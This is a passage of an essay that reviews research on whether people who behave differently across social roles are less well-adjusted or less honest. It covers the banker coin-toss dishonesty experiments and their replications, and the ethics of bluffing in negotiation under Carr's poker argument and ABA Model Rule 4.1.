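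This matters because the spread between adjectives is related to well-being. In Baird's sample of 264 students, those whose ratings differed more between adjectives had more positive feelings (.22), fewer negative ones (−.27) and higher life satisfaction (.17). People who describe themselves as very cheerful and hardly nervous are unsurprisingly happier, and the large gaps between their ratings also lower their differentiation scores.

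The obvious remedy is to calculate how much each adjective's rating varies across roles and ignore the spread between adjectives. When Baird did this, the link with well-being weakened considerably but did not disappear. A second problem is that a person's average limits how much she can vary. To average the maximum on "trustful", she must choose the maximum in every role. Because most people rate themselves fairly high on desirable traits, those who vary most tend to have less of the trait. To remove this effect, Baird estimated how much people with a given average usually vary on each adjective, and kept only each person's difference from that estimate. The corrected score had almost no linear relation to well-being, correlating .04 with negative feelings, .03 with positive feelings and −.02 with life satisfaction.

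The remaining relationship was a curve of the kind Block had expected. People who varied moderately were best off, and those who varied very little or a great deal were worse off. The curve was statistically significant for life satisfaction but only marginal for positive and negative feelings, so it needs support from more than this one sample.

Suppose the negotiator rates her honesty 4 out of 4 in five roles and 0 when bargaining. Her average is about 3.3, so the correction in effect compares her with people who are fairly honest in every role. That is the right comparison for testing whether variation itself goes with unhappiness. But it doesn't show whether she would be happier if she were honest in all six roles, because that would raise her average as well as remove the variation.

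In his second study, Baird asked about a hundred people to carry hand-held computers for a week. Up to eight times a day, an alarm sounded and they rated what they were like at that moment and reported which role they were in. How much their self-ratings changed from moment to moment was not significantly related to any measure of well-being. A sample of that size could easily miss a correlation below about .2, but the result counts against any strong link. Only one of the ways of scoring the questionnaire predicted how much people's ratings changed during the week. Baird (2006) later warned, in *On the Measurement of Intraindividual Personality Variability*, that response styles can add reliable but irrelevant variance to questionnaire scores. A person's variability score might therefore be consistent mainly because she always fills in questionnaires the same way.

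Locke reached a similar conclusion with a different method. He asked 131 students which of 20 traits, half desirable and half undesirable, described them with men and women they knew well, and with men and women they didn't. As in earlier research, students whose descriptions were more consistent across situations had higher self-worth (a correlation of .46). But these students also claimed more good traits and fewer bad ones, and when Locke controlled for this, the correlation fell to a nonsignificant .13.

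The separate kinds of consistency explain why. Students who consistently denied having bad traits had higher self-worth (.45), while those who consistently admitted to them had lower self-worth (−.37). If consistency were good for people in itself, those who consistently admitted to bad traits should have had higher self-worth too. Locke imagines a therapist with a depressed client who was rude on a blind date. Hardly anyone would advise the client to recognize that he is also rude to his friends, family and small children.

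Consistency still mattered somewhat. Among the desirable traits alone, students whose answers agreed more across situations had higher self-worth (.40) and slightly fewer physical symptoms (−.19). This calculation left out 22 students who claimed every good trait in at least one situation, because correlations can't be computed for a profile with no variation. So although the critics have shown that most of the original evidence can't separate variation from thinking well of oneself, they have not shown that variation never matters.

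Locke also describes a 2002 study by Eunkook Suh in which consistency predicted well-being more strongly among American students than among Korean ones. People who knew the students rated the consistent Americans as more likeable and socially skilled, but not the consistent Koreans. Suh's explanation was that the two groups view consistency differently. Locke suggests instead that North Americans gain more from describing themselves favorably, which the usual score would also reflect.

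A meta-analysis, *The divided self and psychological (mal) adjustment* (2013), found overall support for the fragmentation view and a stronger link in more individualistic cultures, so the pattern doesn't come from a few odd samples. But combining studies can't remove a flaw they share, and Locke had already found that the studies he reviewed all used mathematically equivalent scores. The variation by culture is also hard to reconcile with the idea that differing between roles is a malfunction of the mind. At least some of the harm may come from living among people who expect a person to be the same in every role.

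### Differing between roles and being unpredictable within one

Even a perfect differentiation score would not show whether a person behaves the same way at work on Tuesday as on Monday, which matters for the negotiator. Participants rate each role once, in a single sitting, so the score measures only how far a person's view of herself at work differs from her view of herself at home.

Two invented negotiators each have ten conversations with buyers and ten with colleagues. The first misleads nine of the ten buyers about the owner's limit and none of her colleagues. The second misleads five buyers and five colleagues, with no pattern that anyone can find. They tell almost the same number of lies, and if we score each lie as 1 and each truthful answer as 0, the total variance is also almost the same, .2475 for the first and .25 for the second. About 82% of the first negotiator's variance is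 between the two roles, while all of the second's is within them.

If both described their honesty accurately, the second negotiator would get the better differentiation score on that trait. She is equally honest in both roles, so her self-descriptions would match, while the first negotiator would report a large difference. Yet the first negotiator's colleagues can rely on what she tells them, whereas nobody, including a colleague, can predict whether the second's next answer will be honest.

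Only the second negotiator's record contradicts an if-then signature. We should expect someone with a signature to behave differently in different roles, but not to change when every relevant feature of the situation stays the same. Such changes would show up as low profile stability.

*Temporal Stability and Authenticity of Self-Representations in Adulthood* (Diehl, Jacobs and Hastings, 2006) provides some direct evidence about stability within roles. The study examined how 188 young, middle-aged and older adults described themselves in particular roles over time. All five kinds of self-description were considerably stable, and the traits people considered central to themselves were more stable than the peripheral ones. People can therefore hold a distinct and lasting view of who they are in each role. People with more stable descriptions also tended to have higher self-esteem, more positive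 feelings and a clearer self-concept (a confident and well-defined sense of who they are).

Self-concept clarity appears to matter more than differentiation. In *The Divided Self Revisited*, 133 college students completed questionnaires on eight aspects of adjustment, including depression, anxiety and purpose in life. After the researchers accounted for differentiation, adding self-concept clarity increased the explained variance by 9% to 33%. The paper also reports that adjustment was more strongly related to clarity than to differentiation among 31 psychiatric inpatients.

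Together, these studies suggest that an unsettled view of oneself is more of a problem than having different selves for different roles, but the inference is tentative. Clarity scores also rise with the tendency to give socially desirable answers, as Locke notes, so they may have the same flaw as the differentiation score. Older adults had significantly less stable descriptions than others for three of the five kinds, yet few people would take this as a sign of psychological trouble. A stable self-description also doesn't show that someone's conduct is stable, since a manager may tell researchers every year that she is patient at work and be wrong each time.

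Behavior that seems unpredictable within a role can also follow a finer pattern. The psychologist William Fleeson, whose work Baird summarizes, argues that most people regularly show every level of every trait, and that the situation determines which level appears. An uneven record within one role is therefore normal. The first negotiator told one buyer the truth. If he was the only buyer who said he would have to borrow against his house, her answer to him may be part of the pattern. The second negotiator's ten lies may also follow some feature that nobody has thought to record. That explanation, too, would have to predict her answers in new conversations.

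### Contentment and moral soundness

Researchers in this area nearly always judge variation by how the person who varies feels. That test makes sense for a therapist, but the negotiator's critics object to how she treats other people. Her scores for depression and self-esteem don't measure the harm to a buyer who overpaid because he believed her, and she might be cheerful, clear about who she is and entirely comfortable with having cheated him.

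The finding about social norms comes closest to moral character. Baird reports that Donahue and colleagues also found that highly differentiated people tended to be more neurotic, less agreeable and less conscientious, and thought that in extreme cases their trouble with norms led to antisocial and delinquent behavior. Baird asks whether differentiation adds anything to those three traits. Someone who is inconsiderate and irresponsible may well treat people badly, but he can do so in every role. Rejecting conventions also isn't the same as wronging people, since some conventions deserve to be rejected.

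Measures of authenticity can favor the worse person. Suppose two salesmen pressure elderly customers into buying insurance they don't need. One hates it, does it only because he would otherwise lose his job, and lies awake afterwards. The other enjoys it and considers it an expression of who he is. The first would score low on authenticity and high on stress. The second would look healthy on both measures, even though he has no qualms that might protect his customers.

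## Bank employees reminded of their job

To learn whether selling insurance makes a man dishonest, a researcher would have to measure his honesty rather than his peace of mind, and allow for the possibility that he was already dishonest and chose the job because it suited him. In Scientific American's *Banking Culture Primes People to Cheat*, the economist Michel Maréchal asks whether the business culture makes bank employees more dishonest or whether dishonest people choose to work in banks. Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *Financial industry often employs untrustworthy employees* (2020) gives some evidence for the second possibility. It describes research which found that people in the industry are often less trustworthy than others.

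Comparing bankers with other people can't separate the two explanations, so Maréchal and his colleagues Alain Cohn and Ernst Fehr compared bankers with other bankers. They published the experiment in *Nature* in 2014 as *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*. The experiment relies on role salience, or how much a role is on someone's mind at a given moment. If a bank's culture encourages dishonesty, its employees should lie more when they are thinking of themselves as bank employees than when they are thinking about something else.

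### How the experiment worked

The researchers recruited 128 employees of a large international bank and randomly assigned 61 to a job group, which answered questions about their work, and 67 to a leisure group, which answered questions about their free time. According to a University of Zurich summary, for example, the job group was asked which bank they worked at, and the leisure group was asked about their favorite leisure activity. Random assignment should spread any dishonest people the bank had attracted evenly over both groups, so a difference between the groups would have to come from the questions or from chance.

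Each participant next tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results. Participants knew whether heads or tails would win, and each reported win was worth about $20, so someone who claimed ten wins could earn about $200. But they received the money only if they reported at least as many wins as another, randomly chosen person. Anyone who expected others to cheat therefore had an extra reason to cheat too.

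Nobody could tell whether a particular person lied. An honest person gets eight or more wins about once in eighteen attempts, so among 61 honest people about three would do so by luck. Across a whole group of honest people, however, the share of wins should be close to half. If people report all their real wins and also report a fraction *m* of their losses as wins, the reported share of wins is ½ + ½*m*, so *m* is twice the reported share minus one.

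According to the University of Chicago Magazine, the leisure group reported 51.6% wins and the job group 58.2%. The formula gives misreporting rates of about 3% and 16%, respectively. An honest group of this size would report between about 46% and 54% wins in 95 cases out of 100, so the leisure group's figure is compatible with complete honesty and the job group's is not. If the questions had no effect, a difference between the groups at least this large would arise about 3% of the time (*p* = .033), which narrowly meets the usual 5% standard for significance. Among 80 employees of other banks, the difference was in the same direction but just missed that standard (*p* = .069).

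### What the comparison groups ruled out

To check whether being reminded of any job makes people cheat, the researchers ran a very similar study with 133 employees of other industries, asking one group about their jobs and the other about their leisure. Thinking about work did not make these people less honest. *Bankers are more honest than the rest of us* (Collins, 2022) gives the results from the paper's supplement as 59.8% wins after the leisure questions and 55.8% after the job questions.

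Questions about banking might also simply bring money to mind, so the researchers asked students hypothetical questions about working in a bank. These students reported winning 56.4% of their tosses, slightly less than the 57.9% reported by students in the control condition. But Vranka and Houdek (2015), in *Many faces of bankers' identity*, point out that the students could win only $5 per toss, and that questions about a bank may not remind students of money as they would bankers. They suggest that a better check would be to show bankers pictures of banknotes without mentioning their work.

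Vranka and Houdek also noticed that the bankers in the leisure group were unusually honest. The other employees and the students over-reported wins whichever questions they answered. Perhaps the leisure questions made the bankers more honest than usual, and the job questions had no effect. Everyone in the study answered one kind of question or the other, and any question is likely to bring something to mind, so Vranka and Houdek recommend several different control groups.

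This alternative also has a difficulty, since leisure questions would have to make bankers more honest without affecting anyone else's honesty. But the study showed only that these bankers behaved differently in two states of mind, and we can't tell from it which is closer to how they usually behave.

### The same test in other banks

Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, repeated the experiment with 620 employees of a commercial bank in the Asia Pacific region and 148 at another in the Middle East. The table gives the average number of wins people reported out of ten. The last column gives the range of true differences that fits each result (the 95% confidence interval), calculated from the published standard deviations.

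| | Leisure questions | Job questions | Difference | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original bank | 5.16 | 5.82 | 0.66 | 0.03 to 1.28 |
| Asia Pacific bank | 5.30 | 5.40 | 0.10 | −0.17 to 0.37 |
| Middle East bank | 5.49 | 5.69 | 0.20 | −0.37 to 0.77 |

Neither of the new differences was statistically significant. The Asia Pacific result is precise enough to rule out an effect as large as 0.66 in that bank. The Middle East result is too imprecise to rule out either 0.66 or zero.

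The original result was also imprecise, and its range overlaps with both of the others. Even if the effect were the same everywhere, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between the original bank and the Asia Pacific bank about one time in nine, so a difference in banking culture isn't needed to explain why the studies disagree. Small studies that reach significance often overestimate the effect. All three results are consistent with a true difference of about a quarter of a win, and the two new ones are also consistent with no difference.

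Rahwan and colleagues also tested three groups who were not bankers. In two groups of financial regulators, in the Middle East and Europe, the type of question made little difference to the number of wins people reported. But among 242 people in various occupations in the Asia Pacific, those who answered job questions reported 0.37 more wins. This difference was not significant either, but it was nearly four times as large as the difference among the region's bankers, so the study did not reproduce the contrast between bankers and everyone else.

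It isn't clear that the questions brought the job to mind at the Middle East bank. The researchers tested this by asking participants to complete word fragments, some of which could become banking words. In the Asia Pacific bank, the job group formed significantly more of these words than the leisure group, but in the Middle East bank the two groups formed about the same number. Only two of the 71 people in the job group there completed "_ _ o c k" as "stock", while 47 wrote "clock", and many turned the fragment for "broker" into "cooker", a local word for a stove. Rahwan and her coauthors suspect that the puzzles were a poor test for a commercial bank in that region. If the puzzles were a good test, the questions failed to bring the job to mind, and the Middle East experiment didn't create the condition it was meant to study.

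Cohn and his coauthors replied that the banks that agreed to take part were probably the wrong ones. Rahwan's team approached 27 financial institutions, 14 of them investment banks, but only two commercial banks agreed, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (2019). Sloat's *Do dishonest people become bankers, or does banking make them dishonest?* reports that a lawyer who helped with recruitment told the researchers that banks feared the survey would expose weaknesses in their culture. By contrast, the bank in the original study had been through several high-profile legal disputes over its business practices. Cohn and his coauthors also said they had never meant to imply that all banks have a problematic culture, according to Ritter's *Maybe banking culture doesn't always make people dishonest* (2019).

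The point about selection is sound, and Rahwan and her coauthors make it themselves. The 2014 authors also warned in their summary against generalizing to the whole industry. But their paper drew conclusions about "the prevailing business culture in the banking industry", a much broader claim than the one they defended in 2019. Collins objects that the paper's publicity now makes it hard to replicate, because the banks most likely to show the effect are also the least likely to allow a study. This leaves a claim about one unnamed bank, with some weak support from employees of other banks.

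### Why thinking about a job might change honesty

Cohn and his coauthors attribute the difference to the norms of the role. *The Truth-Telling of Truth-Seekers* (Drupp, Khadjavi and Voss, 2024) models how this would work. A person has one level of reporting that fits the norms of her private life, *h*, and another that fits the norms of her job, *j*. She reports a weighted average of the two, (1 − *w*)*h* + *wj*, where *w* is the weight of her professional identity at that moment. Questions about her job raise *w*, and questions about leisure lower it.

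Suppose *h* is 5 wins and *j* is 7. If the questions move *w* from .1 to .4, reported wins rise from 5.2 to 5.8, which is about the rise seen in the original bank. But the same rise would occur if *j* were 6 and the questions moved *w* from .2 to .8. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a very dishonest norm that came weakly to mind from a mildly dishonest one that came strongly to mind. No change in reported wins could mean either that the two norms are the same or that the questions didn't change *w*.

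Drupp and his coauthors tested the model on scientists, whose professional norms ought to favor the truth. In their first experiment, 437 marine scientists tossed a coin four times and earned €5 for each tail they reported. Those asked beforehand about their work claimed four tails less often than those asked about their private lives (9% versus 16%). The effect came from people away from their usual workplace. Those who took part at work reported about the same number of tails after either set of questions, perhaps because they were already thinking of themselves as scientists.

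The effect did not reappear overall in a second experiment with 864 responses from around the world. It held for North Americans, while southern European and East Asian scientists tended to show the opposite effect. If these regional results are real, the same role has different effects in different places. But the results need confirming, because breaking a sample down by region makes chance patterns more likely.

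#### What colleagues do

One result counts against the idea that bankers cheat because thinking about the bank reminds them that their colleagues would. Expecting others to cheat could encourage cheating here, because a participant who reported fewer wins than the person drawn for comparison earned nothing. The original researchers asked 142 other bankers to guess how many wins participants had reported, and paid them for accurate guesses. Their guesses were about the same whether they had first answered questions about their job or about leisure.

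Rahwan's team asked participants what they thought their colleagues had reported. In the Asia Pacific bank, the two groups gave the same answer on average. In the Middle East bank, the job group expected 5.6 wins and the leisure group 5.1, a marginal difference. People there who reported more wins also expected their colleagues to have reported more. But they answered after tossing their own coins, so those who had cheated may have guessed high to excuse themselves.

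The payment rule could also matter without changing bankers' beliefs about their colleagues. *Dishonest or professional behavior?* (Stöckl, 2015) argues that the bankers' conduct in the job group may have met the professional requirements of banking rather than revealed a dishonest culture. As Collins reads the argument, weighing risk against reward is a basic skill in the industry, and a competition for money calls for it. The trigger would then be something like "I am competing for a payoff", and it would remain unclear whether bankers also lie when they aren't competing.

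#### What the public expects of bankers

Vranka and Houdek think that the bankers may have cheated because people expected them to. In the original study, members of the public expected bank employees to cheat about as much as prisoners would. An employee who assumes that people will think he cheated anyway may see little reason to pass up $20. Maréchal and his colleagues themselves found that prison inmates cheated more when reminded of their criminal past, which can be explained without supposing that an employer taught them to cheat.

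In the Asia Pacific, the public's expectations of bankers, doctors, prisoners and people in general did not differ significantly. Rahwan and her coauthors take this as a sign that banking culture varies between countries. The finding fits the reputation explanation equally well, since bankers without a particularly bad reputation have less of a bad reputation to conform to when reminded of their job.

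#### Money and status

The original study found direct support for one further explanation, the belief that financial success determines social status. People in the job group agreed with this more strongly, and those who agreed more also reported more wins. In the two new banks, the job questions did not significantly increase this belief. Rahwan's team also let some of the Asia Pacific bankers toss for a charity, and the number of wins these bankers reported did not differ significantly from the number reported by those tossing for themselves. This suggests that personal gain was not the main reason for the modest cheating in that bank, although the difference came close to significance (*p* = .073).

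#### Knowing that someone is studying you

People may also behave better because they guess what a study is about. By the time of the replication, about 30% of the Asia Pacific participants said they knew of similar research. But the difference between the job and leisure groups was about 0.1 wins whether or not participants knew of such research, so familiarity can't explain why the effect was so small.

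The two teams also described their studies differently. Cohn's team told participants that the topic was life and satisfaction among employees, while Rahwan's said it was norms and attitudes among professionals, which might have put people on their guard. To test this, Rahwan's team gave different descriptions to 925 American online workers. Those who read one like the original reported 5.84 wins, and those who read one like the replication's reported 5.99, not a significant difference. But online workers take part in many studies and may skip the introduction, so bankers who answer a survey with their employer's approval could still be more careful.

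In a later experiment, *Bad bankers no more?* (Huber and Huber, 2020) asked 415 finance professionals and 270 students to report one of two numbers, when reporting the true one paid less. The instructions described the decision in abstract terms, in a neutral setting or in a financial one. The professionals were more honest in the financial setting, but the setting made no difference to the students. Huber and Huber found that concern for reputation played a major part.

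This does not directly contradict the coin-toss result. Cohn's team changed what people were thinking about before an unrelated task, while Huber and Huber changed what the task itself appeared to be. Unlike a false report about a coin, a false number in a financial setting looks like professional misconduct, which can end a career. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that bankers have a single "work mode" in which they lie more. A separate investment experiment is also hard to reconcile with that idea. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal found that bank employees took significantly less risk when questions about their job made their professional identity salient, contrary to the popular image of reckless bankers.

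### A group's average and one person's pattern

Each bank employee answered only one set of questions and did the coin task once. We therefore never see the same person in both states of mind, and we can't use the difference between the groups to identify who changed.

At each of two imaginary banks, 61 people answer the job questions, and eight who would otherwise have been honest then claim ten wins. At the first bank, the same eight people do this every time the experiment is run. At the second, a different eight do it each time. Both banks would produce the original study's difference of 0.66 wins, but only the first has employees with a stable if-then signature.

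An average of zero is no more informative about individuals. If half of a bank's employees became reliably less honest when they thought about work, and the other half reliably more honest, the changes would cancel out. The Asia Pacific result could therefore hide strong signatures in every employee, or it could mean that nobody there changed.

To find a signature, researchers would have to bring the same employees back many times, alternate the two kinds of question, and check whether each person's pattern recurred, as the camp researchers did with profile stability. Someone who claimed ten wins whenever he had been thinking about work would soon stand out, because an honest person would win all ten tosses twice in a row only about once in a million attempts. Someone who misreported one losing toss in six as a win would be much harder to catch. He would need about 150 tosses after job questions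 before his total stood clearly above chance, and by then he would surely have guessed what the questions were for. Even then, the camp researchers' method would measure only how he differed from his colleagues.

The coin toss also has nothing to do with banking. Whatever a role may permit, no bank asks its employees to lie to researchers about coin tosses, so an employee who does has carried something from the role into an unrelated task. The negotiator would be doing the same if she talked about her job over breakfast and then cheated at a coin toss. If she did this regularly, her dishonesty would depend on thinking of herself as a negotiator rather than on negotiating with a buyer, and the colleague who asks her for the owner's real price would have reason to doubt her answer.

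## The honest person who bluffs in negotiations

The bank employees who misreported their coin tosses lied to researchers who had no particular reason to expect it, whereas the negotiator lies to a buyer who probably doubts her already and may be telling a similar lie himself. She is easiest to defend if she even declares income that nobody could trace and tells restaurants when they undercharge her. She is also very good at her job, and people who have bargained against her call her ruthless.

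### What "ruthless" might mean

The owner of the warehouse will take $800,000, and the buyer wants to know how low he would go. A ruthless negotiator might do any of these things:

- She hides the limit by refusing to discuss what the owner would accept.
- She overstates the owner's reluctance by claiming that he will never go below $900,000.
- She invents a rival offer by claiming that another firm has bid $880,000.
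- She lies about a defect by assuring the buyer that the roof is sound when she knows it leaks.

Charles Sherwood, in *A Lie Is a Lie* (2021), defines lying as asserting something one believes to be false in order to deceive and disadvantage someone else. By that definition, the negotiator lies in every case except when she hides the limit. Sherwood argues that a lie in a business negotiation is as wrong as a lie anywhere else, barring exceptional circumstances.

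Even so, the lies can do the buyer different amounts of harm. Suppose the warehouse is worth $950,000 to him with a sound roof, and a new roof costs $200,000. If the bluff about the owner's limit persuades him to pay $900,000, he gains $50,000 instead of a possible $150,000, but he is still better off than if he had walked away. If he pays $900,000 because he believes the roof is sound, he gets a building worth $750,000 to him and loses $150,000. An invented offer can have either effect. It may only hurry him, but if he is unsure what the warehouse is worth, he may take the other firm's bid as evidence of its value and pay more than he would otherwise have thought reasonable.

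So "ruthless in negotiations" can describe someone who fights for the largest share of a mutual gain, or someone who commits fraud. People slide easily from one to the other. Sherwood imagines Zach, a salesman whose firm has had no enquiries about its new packaging machine and whose boss would almost give one away. Zach tells a regular customer that others are very interested and that his boss will never allow a discount. They eventually agree on 20% off. Zach has overstated his firm's reluctance to discount and invented other customers in a single friendly reply, and Sherwood notes that many people would call this normal tactics.

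In experiments, many people do more than bluff about their limit. Sherwood describes a simulation by Karl Aquino and Thomas Becker in which 96 MBA students played a vehicle manufacturer buying hoods from a supplier. The students knew that the hood would be obsolete in three years, which made the contract much less attractive to the supplier. When the supplier asked how long the contract would last, 2% told the truth, 43% concealed it and 55% lied. In another simulation, about a faulty hard drive, 39% lied when asked directly and 25% lied without being asked. These lies were about what the other side was getting, so they resemble the lie about the roof more than the bluff about the limit. But students risk little in an exercise, and we can't know from these figures whether the liars were honest elsewhere.

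### Carr's poker argument

Albert Carr gave the best-known defense of bluffing in a 1968 article in the *Harvard Business Review*. He argued that business has the impersonal character of a game, with its own strategy and ethics. In his view, nobody expects poker players to follow the principles preached in churches, and a player may properly bluff a friend. *Albert Carr on Business Ethics* quotes him comparing most business bluffing to bluffing in poker, "which does not reflect on the morality of the bluffer".

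If Carr is right, the puzzle about the negotiator disappears. She would still have an if-then pattern, but her bluffing in negotiations would be no more relevant to her moral character than how she plays chess.

Poker has limits too. A player may bet heavily on a bad hand but may not mark the cards, and lying about the roof looks more like marking the cards. According to Sherwood, Carr thought the law set the rules of the game and that managers had no moral duties beyond it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When Is It Legal to Lie in Negotiations?* points out that he also assumed the law prohibits only the most blatant forms of fraud, which leaves a player free to do a great deal.

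Carr also claimed that business requires these practices. *Albert Carr “Is Business Bluffing Ethical?”*, a philosophy teacher's outline of the article, notes that Carr conflates survival with success, which is very different. A negotiator who would go bankrupt if she stopped bluffing has a better excuse than one who would get a smaller bonus.

The main reply to Carr is that a game excuses bluffing only among people who know the rules and have chosen to play. *The Moral Poker Face* argues that poker players know to expect bluffing, while people in everyday situations often don't. Sherwood argues that people can expect something without agreeing to it, as when someone whose job forces him to live in a dangerous neighborhood expects to be mugged. Many managers likewise negotiate because their job requires it, and everyone has to buy some things. Sherwood accepts that tourists who haggle over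 a rug in a bazaar may have consented to hearing lies, if only grudgingly, because they expect them and could easily go without the rug.

People outside the negotiation haven't agreed to anything either. A poker loss usually affects only the players. Zach's machine packages medicines, and if his bluff raises its price, patients and health services may pay some of the difference.

Sherwood also argues that consent to lying would defeat itself. If both sides had agreed that Zach might lie, he could say so openly without losing anything. But his claims would then mean only that there may or may not be other customers and that his boss may or may not refuse a discount, and the customer would learn nothing from them. Zach hopes to be believed, so he can't also claim that everyone had agreed not to believe him.

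This argument is flawed because it would also rule out poker. Players openly accept that any bet may be a bluff, but bets still carry information because opponents don't know which ones are bluffs, and a failed bluff costs money. A false limit is risky too, because the buyer may believe it and leave. Even a buyer who doesn't take $900,000 literally can infer that the owner is unlikely to accept $600,000.

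The legal idea of assumption of risk may be a better test than consent. A spectator hit by a ball at a baseball game never agreed to be hit, but he knew that balls fly into the stands and chose to sit there. It also has to be fair to leave him to bear the harm. A property company that buys warehouses every month knowingly risks being bluffed when it asks an owner for the lowest price he would accept. A couple buying premises for their first business may not know about that risk. It is hard to see why any buyer should bear the loss if a direct answer about the roof is false.

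### What Model Rule 4.1 allows

American lawyers, who negotiate for a living, have a written rule that separates bluffing from fraud, Rule 4.1 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Nearly all US jurisdictions have adopted the Model Rules in identical or comparable language (Cohen, Helzer and Creo, 2022, *Honesty Among Lawyers*). Under Nebraska's version, a lawyer representing a client may not knowingly make a false statement of material fact or law to a third person (Nebraska Judicial Branch, *§ 3-504.1. Truthfulness in statements to others*). The lawyer must also disclose a material fact when that is the only way to avoid assisting a client's crime or fraud, unless the confidentiality rule forbids disclosure.

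Under comment 2 of the official comments, estimates of price or value and a party's intentions about what settlement it would accept ordinarily don't count as statements of material fact, because of "generally accepted conventions in negotiation." An ethics committee opinion discussed in The Law for Lawyers Today's *Must Lawyers Always Tell the Truth Even When Negotiating Settlement Agreements* (2024) treats statements about negotiating goals and willingness to compromise the same way. But the committee considered it a false statement of material fact to misstate a cost that is really only $20 per employee.

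The word "ordinarily" was added later because, according to the American Bar Association's explanation reproduced in *Vt. R. Prof. Cond. 4.1*, an estimate of price or value could sometimes be a false statement of fact. The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* offers a more practical test, under which a stated settlement position is acceptable posturing but a specific, verifiable falsehood is not. The rule would apply to the negotiator if she were a lawyer.

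| What she does | Is it a false statement? | Position under Rule 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hides the owner's limit | No | Allowed, since she has no general duty to volunteer facts |
| Overstates his reluctance | Yes | Ordinarily allowed under comment 2 |
| Invents a rival offer | Yes | Probably forbidden |
| Says the leaking roof is sound | Yes | Forbidden |

An invented rival offer is the hardest bluff to classify. Arizona's bar gives the example of a lawyer who claims to have evidence that doesn't exist, and inventing a bid seems much the same. But Sherwood, relying on the legal scholar Richard Shell, reports that courts have very rarely found invented outside interest to be fraudulent. A lawyer might therefore break the profession's rule with little risk of losing a lawsuit.

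Silence about the roof is also less safe than the first row of the table might suggest. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* includes a comment that partly true but misleading statements can be misrepresentations. A negotiator who knows about the leak and says that the roof was replaced ten years ago may break the rule even though her statement is true. Minnesota's rule is also stricter on its face, since it prohibits false statements of fact whether or not the fact is material.

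### How lawyers apply the rule

Art Hinshaw and Jess Alberts asked practicing lawyers what they would do if a client learned just before a negotiation that he was wrong about a critical fact, and asked them not to tell the other side. Indisputably's *Overcoming the Difficulties of Teaching Negotiation Ethics* reports that 19% of the 734 lawyers would agree, although agreeing means joining in a fraud and clearly violates Rule 4.1. Across the whole survey, nearly a third were willing to engage in fraudulent and unethical negotiation when a client asked, and another 20% weren't sure what they would do, according to ASU News' *Hinshaw paper explores negotiation ethics*.

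Almost all the lawyers who agreed to the client's first request justified it by saying the confidentiality rules and attorney-client privilege protected the information. But a duty to keep a client's secret doesn't entitle a lawyer to help him bargain on a claim both of them know is false. The lawyers may sincerely have misunderstood their duties, or they may have wanted to please the client and found a respectable reason afterwards. A lawyer who misunderstood the rule should answer differently once someone explains it, while one who wanted an excuse will probably look for another.

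Cohen and her coauthors examined cases in which the rules leave lawyers more choice. They asked 215 US lawyers, more than half of them from Pennsylvania, how far they saw negotiation as a game. The lawyers rated eight statements from 1 (not at all true) to 5 (completely true). One statement was that the goal is to beat your opponent, and another, close to Carr's thesis, was that someone's behavior in a negotiation reflects nothing about their true character. The average rating across the eight was 1.95, close to "slightly true".

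The lawyers then read three stories in which the other side had made a mistake and no rule clearly required them to correct it. In one, the opposing lawyer wrongly believes that the plaintiff can't work. About 56% of the lawyers said they would be unlikely to settle without correcting him, and 24% said they would be likely to. (The paper's text reverses these percentages, but the average answer of 2.54 out of 5 is possible only with the split given here.) In another, the other side's draft contract leaves a company off the list of those the client may not work for. In the last, investigators have filmed the client's twin brother working on a roof and mistaken him for the supposedly disabled client.

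In all three stories, lawyers who saw negotiation more as a game were less willing to correct the other side (correlations of .14, .25 and .17). The lawyers also completed questionnaires on honesty, guilt and how much being moral mattered to them. Those with higher scores saw negotiation slightly less as a game (−.17). They were also more willing to be open about the contract (.15) and the twin (.17), but not significantly more so about the plaintiff who could work (.08).

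If behavior in a negotiation had nothing to do with a person's morality, these correlations should be about zero. They count against Carr, but only slightly. A correlation of .17 means that character scores account for about 3% of the differences in what lawyers said they would do, so many lawyers could still be upright in general and hard on their opponents. The character scores are also self-reports, and the study can't show whether seeing negotiation as a game makes people less honest or appeals to people who are already less honest. All three stories are about leaving a mistake uncorrected, so they don't test bluffing about price, where Carr's case is strongest.

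### Whether a role can turn a lie into something else

Comment 2 has much the same effect as permitting lawyers to lie about price, because it doesn't count what they say about price as a statement of material fact. In *Are Lawyers Liars?* (1998), the Harvard philosopher Arthur Applbaum calls this a redescription of lying. The rules forbid "dishonesty", but they use the word in a narrow sense that excludes much of what ordinary morality would include. He concludes that "though lawyers are not Liars®, they might still be liars".

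The idea behind redescription has some basis, because some acts exist only within a practice. Nobody can steal second base without the rules of baseball, and it would be absurd to accuse the runner of theft. On this view, a lawyer who states a false limit is engaging in zealous advocacy, and we can judge the act only by the rules of advocacy.

In *Ethics for Adversaries* (2000), Applbaum replies that a new description of an act doesn't remove the old one. A company may call its conduct the nonperformance of a contract, but it has still broken a promise. The comparison with baseball fails because the runner hasn't taken anyone's property, so the ordinary meaning of "steal" never applied to him. The lawyer, however, has tried to make someone believe what he knows to be false, which is what "lie" ordinarily means. Applbaum also asks why anyone would make such statements if the other side didn't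 take them as factual.

A professional can also try to attribute her lies to her role rather than to herself. Applbaum tests this with two imaginary countries. In Badland, everyone cheats and manipulates for personal gain. In Roland, everyone appoints someone else as a trustee, and the trustees cheat and manipulate on behalf of those they serve. The same people suffer the same harms, yet the citizens of Roland are proud of their devotion to duty. Their promises to one another can't justify their cheating and manipulation, just as a contract killer's promise can't justify a murder.

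The negotiator is open to this criticism if she defends her bluffing by saying she would never do it for herself. Her loyalty to the owner may explain why she bluffs, and we might like her better for it, but the buyer pays $900,000 whether she bluffs for the owner or for herself.

The usual defense of adversarial roles is that they serve everyone in the long run. For lawyers, the argument is that vigorous argument on both sides produces more truth and justice than any other system. Zipursky (2010) sets out this version in a review of *A Modern Legal Ethics* by Daniel Markovits, who rejects it. Markovits defends lawyers in other ways, but he concedes at the start of the book that they "lie and cheat". The usual defense may hold in court, where the opponent can answer and a judge decides, but it doesn't suit the sale of a warehouse, because nobody in the negotiation has the job of finding out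 what the warehouse is worth.

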